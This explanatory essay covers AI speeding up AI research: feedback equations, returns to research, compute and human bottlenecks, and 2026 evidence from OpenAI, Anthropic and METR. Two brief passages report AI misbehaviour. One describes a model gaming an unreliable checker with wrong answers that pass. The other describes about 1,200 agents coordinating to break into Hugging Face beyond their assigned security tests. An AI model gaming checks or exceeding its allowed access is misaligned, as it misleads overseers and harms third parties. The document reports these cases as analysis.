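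If the model's success rate rises to 50%, it may also start to solve harder problems that it always failed before, which gives it something new to learn from. The improvement fades when the model solves all the available problems or none of them, because every attempt then gets the same mark and there is no way to tell which ones to imitate.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how powerful such a loop can be. It began with the rules of a game and no examples of human play. At each turn, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning from each position, and AlphaZero used it to search through possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network's first suggestions, so AlphaZero trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and who would win the game. The improved network made the next search stronger.

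The rules determined the result of every game without error. Since AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent was always about the right strength. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the best existing programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, the fully trained version won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, though it needed separate training for each.

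The four hours don't include the years of research behind the method, and chess programs had already been better than people for about two decades. AI Impacts considers the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in one system's ability to play several games, but has not investigated it. It asks whether anyone had tried hard to improve on that measure before, and adds that one jump among many lines of AI research would be weak evidence that others are coming.

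Language models can learn from mathematics and programming problems in a similar way. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The training rewarded correct answers and use of a required format, and it did not start with worked examples of reasoning. As Chan and colleagues point out, the main question is how far this approach can spread beyond fields where answers can be checked quickly and reliably.

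An unreliable checker causes the most trouble on the hardest problems. The table is based on a hypothetical checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

| Attempts that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Accepted answers that are right, if 1% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are right, if 10% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 84% | 34% |
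| 1% | 63% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 1% |

A checker that wrongly passes 1% of bad answers is quite useful when the model succeeds 5% of the time. But when the model succeeds only 0.1% of the time, more than nine out of ten accepted answers are wrong. The model may then learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check instead of learning to solve the problem. This can also happen when another AI does the checking. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites research showing that when a reward model, an AI trained to score answers, selects the training data, repeated retraining can push a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident writing higher scores, the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

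Slow checks limit the loop even when they are accurate. A program might test a piece of code in a second, so a model can try 100 versions, learn from the results and start again within minutes. If testing a new crop takes six months, researchers can plant 100 varieties at once, but they get only two rounds of learning a year. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. They include AI research among the fields where systems can test their ideas quickly.

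### Copies that learn on the job

Ordinary work produces a lot of feedback that no program could supply, such as whether a client liked a video or whether a repair lasted. But a model whose weights stay fixed doesn't retain these lessons the way an employee would. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after release.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that companies struggle to get humanlike work from AI in large part because models don't retain what they learn from one session to the next. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. A model could become quite good at his style after he rewrote its early attempts, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student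 away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes about what went wrong.

Patel expects a very large jump in the value of AI once models can learn on the job. Unlike people, copies of a model could combine what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Learning on the job would itself require an important advance, but after that, he thinks the system might soon become superintelligent in practice without any further improvement in its algorithms.

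If 100,000 copies of an AI system each worked for one day, together they would gain as much experience as a person working 250 days a year gains in 400 years. As the system became more useful, customers would use more copies, which would add more experience.

But much of that experience would overlap. The thousandth copy to process the same kind of invoice would learn little that the first 999 had not. Some lessons would apply only to a particular customer, and many companies would refuse to let a supplier share what its AI learned from their private work. Mistakes could also spread to every copy. If the copies judged their own work badly and learned from those judgements, they would have the same problem as the loop with the unreliable checker.

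Patel doubts that continual learning will arrive suddenly. Because AI companies want to release new methods quickly, he expects people to see a broken early version well before one that learns as a person does. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level could take another five to ten years. He therefore expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage. By the definition used here, such gradual improvement would be fast growth without a jump.

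*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to the June essay, argues that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would gradually reorganise their work around what the models do well. If so, continual learning would add less when it arrived.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that there are partial substitutes, such as the saved notes and search tools described earlier, but that the problem isn't solved. Full training runs can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest avoiding that wait by repeatedly giving the same model extra training, but they say it's unclear how far this can go.

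Copies can already share some of what they find by writing to one another. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The messages helped the agents during that task, but later copies would benefit only if they could read them or received further training.

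In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that current systems learn too little from each experience and can't judge their own work reliably enough to learn from it safely. He sees both shortcomings as matters of degree, and both abilities are improving, which again points to gradual progress.

But Greenblatt also explained why a complete solution could have dramatic effects. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to carry out training runs of 10^27 operations, or about 3,300 human lifetimes, before long. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computation, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. If it needed far more computation than a brain to learn the same things, it would improve more slowly. He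 expects AI companies to fully automate their own research before AI can match the best human learners.

*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI development, describes companies retraining their models on recent work every week and eventually every day, until better methods replace this clumsy process. One of its authors also replied to Patel. He gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, mainly because he expected AI systems to be doing much of the research by then.

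## When AI does AI research: the feedback equation

Forecasts like that depend on how much faster research goes once AI systems do it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about investment. It uses the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI gains by putting its mental effort into improving AI.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of the reaction's products. If the neutrons released immediately had given a return of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each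 cycle takes as well as on the return per cycle.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. If the return is well below 1, AI research fizzles, because each further gain needs exponentially more work and a million brilliant AI researchers achieve only a little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises economic growth. If it is far above 1, the first system that can profitably improve itself does so very quickly. Past economic growth might be a poor guide, because people could never use the proceeds of their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. He wanted each side to write down the returns it assumed, so that others could check them against history.

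### An equation for the loop

Many attempts to do this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

**dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed workforce adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth keeps falling.

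With a fixed human workforce, growth is slower than exponential for any β above zero. Full automation changes this because the software then supplies the labour. If A measures efficiency, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With C as the available computing power:

**L = C × A, so dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)**

The new exponent, φ (phi), equals 1 + λ − β. Building chip factories takes years, so these models usually hold C constant to isolate the effect of software. In the table, A starts at 1 and the units are set so that δ × C^λ equals 1. A would therefore double in one unit of time if it kept its starting pace.

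| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| φ = 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| φ = 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 400 | no finite value |

Growth is exponential when φ = 1 and hyperbolic when φ is greater than 1, in which case the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord calls this exponent r, but Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort, λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. From here on, r has this second meaning. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2 but the exponent φ is 1.25. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when a bigger AI workforce adds more to progress than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away.

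Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with simple arithmetic. In its example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If those later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, because the workforce has doubled.

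Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the result is really an explosion of labour. Researchers could also use their time to make AI more intelligent, so the equation may understate what is possible. But even with endless cheap labour, AI might do badly in fields where nobody can reliably score its answers.

### What the historical data imply

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. In one rough example from Forethought, the typical class of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4.

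Estimates for AI itself are lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

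Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress would be ten times as fast, and five weeks would bring as much as a year does now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of today's pace, all 8.5 take about 17 months.

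By the same formula, A would reach infinity two months later, so the formula must fail by about then. The λ estimate of 1.40 is also suspicious, because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Perhaps some of the progress attributed to researchers came from growing compute. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If r were below 1, this loop would not produce the speed-up at all.

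In another respect, the calculation may be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI systems working on research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could run about 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the number could be ten times higher or lower. Forethought expects a workforce of this kind to cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months almost immediately. It also warns that the first fully capable systems might need so much computing time that ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

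Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows further. If r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. For someone worried about the first year, the starting pace matters almost as much as whether r exceeds 1.

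### Better researchers or just more of them

The feedback equation assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

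Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up until people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. For progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff, both have to improve fast enough, which means that the return for each must exceed 1.

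In Tadepalli's central figures for efficiency, what AI can do with the same compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, gives a return of 1.07. If that return were only about 6% lower, it would be at the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

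He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

The speed of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Published estimates of this growth vary widely. One, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is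 9% a year when limited to improvements that help equally at every scale.

Tadepalli's capability figure may be too generous. The earlier calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that a system may be unable to do some tasks however short they are, and a longer time horizon would not necessarily automate those. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder. But the model does not allow for AI with much better research judgement than any person, except as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation. The finding that efficiency could be the weaker link is more useful than the nearly even split.

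### Ideas get harder to find

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns, limited compute for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a long time. Diminishing returns are already part of r, but r may not stay at its historical value.

Past researchers had more compute every few years, so they could look for easy improvements at each new scale. If compute stops growing, those opportunities disappear. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both an explosion and a fizzle. Chan and colleagues add that economists have mostly tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what happens at ten or a hundred times that rate.

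Some omissions bias the estimates in the other direction. Most estimates consider only the main training run and ignore gains from later training and better tools. Ho and Whitfill use the number of paper authors to measure the number of researchers, which could make r too high or too low, depending on whose work contributed.

Eventually r must fall, since a fixed set of computers can't become infinitely useful. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after full automation, efficiency could improve between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold before reaching effective limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so even a very fast explosion could deliver only 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

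### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers don't just think. They train models to see which ideas work, and more researchers don't automatically get more computers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which researchers and compute can only partly replace each other. If the two have equal weight, it can be written as:

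**Research speed = (½ × compute^−0.2 + ½ × researchers^−0.2)^−5**

Compute and researchers both start at 1. As the number of researchers grows without limit, their term shrinks to zero, leaving (½)^−5, or 32. So even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

That would rule out endless acceleration, but a thirtyfold speed-up would still compress a year's progress into 12 days. A commenter also objected that the formula doesn't fit history, because the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by many orders of magnitude without either becoming the hard limit that the formula predicts. The author accepted this argument against the simple version, but found it less convincing if progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models.

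How large a useful experiment must be may be the most important question here. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each 1% as large as its main training run. Software that halves the compute each experiment needs would let it run 200. But if the company uses the same software to train a model effectively twice as large, and a useful experiment still has to be 1% of that size, it can again run only 100. Chan and colleagues say that the limited evidence suggests software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow this way.

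Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also tend to need the most compute to find and test. But researchers can sometimes learn a lot from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A large AI workforce could also check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop unpromising ones early and study the results in more depth. It could choose work that uses little compute, such as improving the tools around a finished model. Nobody has good enough data to say how much these methods would help, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

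### Tasks that still need people

If AI can do only part of the research, people can spend all their time on the rest, but they may still limit overall progress. How much they limit it depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A σ of 0 means extra work on one task can't make up for a shortfall in another at all. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, taken from a model by Epoch AI.

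The table applies his formula to an unlimited supply of AI labour. It shows how much research a human team could then do, as a multiple of what it could do without AI.

| Share of tasks only people can do | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| σ = 0.61 | 6 | 370 | 130,000 |

The first row matches the earlier example of an AI that waits for people to do 10% of a job. The second row is far more favourable, because abundant AI work makes up for much of the shortage of human work. Published estimates of how well compute and researchers can substitute for each other range from hardly at all to very well, so there is little direct evidence on whether the last few human tasks will matter.

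In both rows, research speed has a ceiling if the human share stays fixed, but the ceiling rises as that share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite these bottlenecks. They acknowledge that nobody knows which tasks will remain difficult.

In 2025 Interconnects expected AI to become reliable at a wide range of tasks, while largely the same constraints as before would still limit software work. AI companies now report that their systems write most of their code, so AI has already taken over at least one large task. But writing code faster doesn't necessarily help people decide what to build or make experiments finish sooner.

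### Training takes time

Even if AI could do every task, a new system might take months to train. Companies could reduce this delay by giving an existing model extra training, as described earlier, or by shortening the training of new models. In Forethought's example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten of the gain to make the next model more powerful and the remaining factor of three to shorten its training, so a two-month run would take about three weeks.

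If each training run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time might eventually approach zero. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But Ord shows that training time can approach zero too slowly to produce an asymptote.

### Ord on generation time

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but progress comes in steps because an AI can't help build its successor until the AI itself exists. Ord calls the time between one AI and its successor the generation time.

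Suppose A starts at 2, and every three months a new generation adds A² to A. The first three successors reach 6, 42 and 1,806, and the fourth, after a year, exceeds three million. If A instead grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity after about six weeks, before the first successor was ready.

Growth in the stepped version is faster than any exponential, but a finite number of finite steps can never add up to infinity. To reach an asymptote, the loop would have to run infinitely many times in a finite period, so generation times would have to shrink toward zero quickly enough to keep their total finite. Halving the time at each step, as in the speed explosion described earlier, is quick enough. Generation times of 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5, and a million take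 14.4.

An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough. If they do, adding the same small amount each generation is sufficient, but otherwise even enormous gains aren't enough.

A falling doubling time doesn't show that growth has a vertical asymptote either. If each new system improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last one did, the doubling time can approach zero while each generation still takes three months. Growth is then faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Smooth equations can also produce this kind of growth. For example, if dA/dt equals A × log A, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is a narrow special case in smooth models, but it is the normal case when each step has a minimum length.

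Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A new method of making chips may take decades to develop, and better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of such improvements if the model itself didn't change.

He thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. At first, A grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it slows as the system runs out of room to improve. This path never approaches a vertical asymptote, but the middle phases could still transform AI quickly.

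### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to make self-improving AI vastly more intelligent than humans. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that expecting this outcome involves a strong claim about growth, which needs correspondingly strong evidence. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance, as in chess.

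His criticism applies to the arguments by Chalmers and Bostrom described earlier. Chalmers's argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Even if that were true near the human level, it might fail after several rounds of design. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff also depends on recalcitrance staying low.

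Progress could still accelerate as ideas get harder to find if the AI workforce grows quickly enough to compensate, and the central estimates of r suggest that it might. Physical limits also need not be near. Forethought argues that humans were just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is little reason to expect progress to stop just above our level. Whether gains look steady also depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises steadily, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

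Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable. The reply depends on estimates, most of which have ranges that include a fizzle. They come from a period when people did nearly all the research and compute was growing rapidly. The estimates make an explosion a serious possibility, but they don't establish that it would continue for many generations. Even a shorter burst could matter a great deal. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

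### When smooth growth looks like a jump

The feedback equation does not make A jump from one value to another. Suppose AI took over the last human research task overnight and made research ten times as fast. The rate of progress would change at once, but the software would not immediately be any better. It would then gain nine years on its old trend each year, putting it ten years ahead after about 13 months.

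The change would probably be less abrupt than that. Forethought expects AI to automate most research tasks before it automates all of them, and argues that ordinary improvements feeding back into research could cause an explosion without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

People outside the company could still see a jump. If it releases a model every six months while its research runs at ten times the old pace, each release contains five years of progress at the old rate. Measured against the old trend in public releases, that jump would be about as large as the one in computer chess in 2007. At thirty times the old pace, each release would contain 15 years of progress, which is more than the ten-year jump that AI Impacts considers rare. The company's own staff might have tested dozens of intermediate versions and seen a smooth curve.

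If the company can't build useful intermediate versions, its staff would see large steps too. This could happen if training still took months while each generation brought a much larger improvement than the last, as in Ord's stepped example. Someone who knew the rule could predict 1,806 after seeing 2, 6 and 42, so they would not see it as a departure from the trend, but nobody would have had a system at 200 or 900 to test first.

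## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback equation describes what would happen once AI did nearly all the research. To judge how far this has begun, it helps to distinguish the share of research work that AI does, the amount each researcher gets done, and the pace at which new AI systems improve. AI's share of the work can grow a lot while the pace hardly changes, because faster coding doesn't make experiments finish sooner. A team that runs three times as many experiments may also learn only a little more.

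### From the share of work to the speed of research

Amdahl's law links the share of a job that gets faster to the speed of the whole job. It takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than people hope, because some steps can't be split up. Applied to AI, it becomes:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)**

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times as fast AI does that part. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 80%, it would go five times as fast.

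| Share of working time that AI takes over | 26% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part takes no time | 1.35 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| AI's part goes three times as fast | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

In the first row, going from 80% to 90% doubles the overall speed, although AI takes over only another tenth of the work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that this gives companies a growing incentive to automate whatever people still do. They quote Anthropic's finding that its AI system, Claude, spends around 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond.

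The formula is easy to misuse because p has to be a share of the time people used to spend on the work. If AI writes 80% of the code, and writing code used to take a quarter of a researcher's week, AI has taken over only 20% of her time, so she can work at most 1.25 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time she spends writing instructions for the AI and checking its work.

Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a researcher with AI help can try ideas she would never have had time for. She can also shift her effort towards whatever AI makes easy. How much this helps depends on whether there is enough computing power to test the extra ideas.

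### What the companies count

AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. By November it was above 90%. But a high share doesn't show that AI has replaced any human work. If programmers wrote as much code as before and AI added nine times as much, AI's share would be 90% even though it had replaced none of their work. The share also can't rise much further, however much the systems improve.

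Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it measures who is responsible for a task, on six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At the "AI leads" level, AI does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that over 90% of the work had reached at least the "AI collaborates" level, and that the share AI led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

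That 26% can't go directly into Amdahl's formula, because people still spend time supervising the tasks that AI leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so bias in those models could affect the result. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects some real change, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions.

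The AI needed a lot of help. Help Net Security reports that someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. AI still rarely did high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents, AI systems that carry out work on a computer, completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

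These are real tasks, so they are more relevant than an artificial test, but the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI itself gave this warning, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and gave them more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If researchers started giving them harder tasks, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

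OpenAI (2026) also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August, and 5.7 by October. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, however much the agent gets done, and may produce far more or far less than a person's day. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, rose from just over $600 in August to $2,400 in October.

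### How much more a researcher gets done

The resources people would give up to keep a coding agent are a better sign of its usefulness than how long it runs. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If 60% of a team working with the agents gets as much done as the full team without agents, each remaining person does about 1.7 times as much. But if researchers duplicate as much work as in the earlier example, where four times the labour brought twice the progress, research goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The survey was also hypothetical, since no respondent's team was actually cut by 40%.

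The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the code OpenAI ships per active contributor has risen several-fold since before 2025. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her experiments, so she would need only twice as much code. Since the reported increase is larger than that, either research doesn't need code and thought in fixed proportions, or much of the additional code is worth little.

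Thomas Kwa of METR takes the more optimistic view of Anthropic's rising code output. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, he argues that researchers there may be more than twice as productive as they would be without AI, though he notes that others at METR disagree. One reader replied with the fixed-proportions case. Another comment described a company that could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

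Experiments are closer to the goal of research than code is. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Researchers had also gained access to more computing power, which probably contributed along with AI, so AI's part is hard to measure.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but their answers can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

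The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial no longer shows whether AI helps programmers. The trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report about the risks of its models. METR objected to the sample size and to the framing and coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

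### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In a report published on 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

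METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI caused the doubling. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. But METR stressed that the 80% estimate was very uncertain, and that other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

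Anthropic's staff thought AI was helping them far more than the index suggests. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

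The two figures could both be right. By Amdahl's law, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But exaggeration could explain the gap equally well, so being able to reconcile the figures is no reason to trust the poll.

Part of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A single jump would be a one-off gain, whereas a faster rate would keep adding to the company's lead over its old trend. He thinks the internal models rule out the single jump. Including the newest ones also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9, in METR's report. Six weeks before that report, the system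 card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

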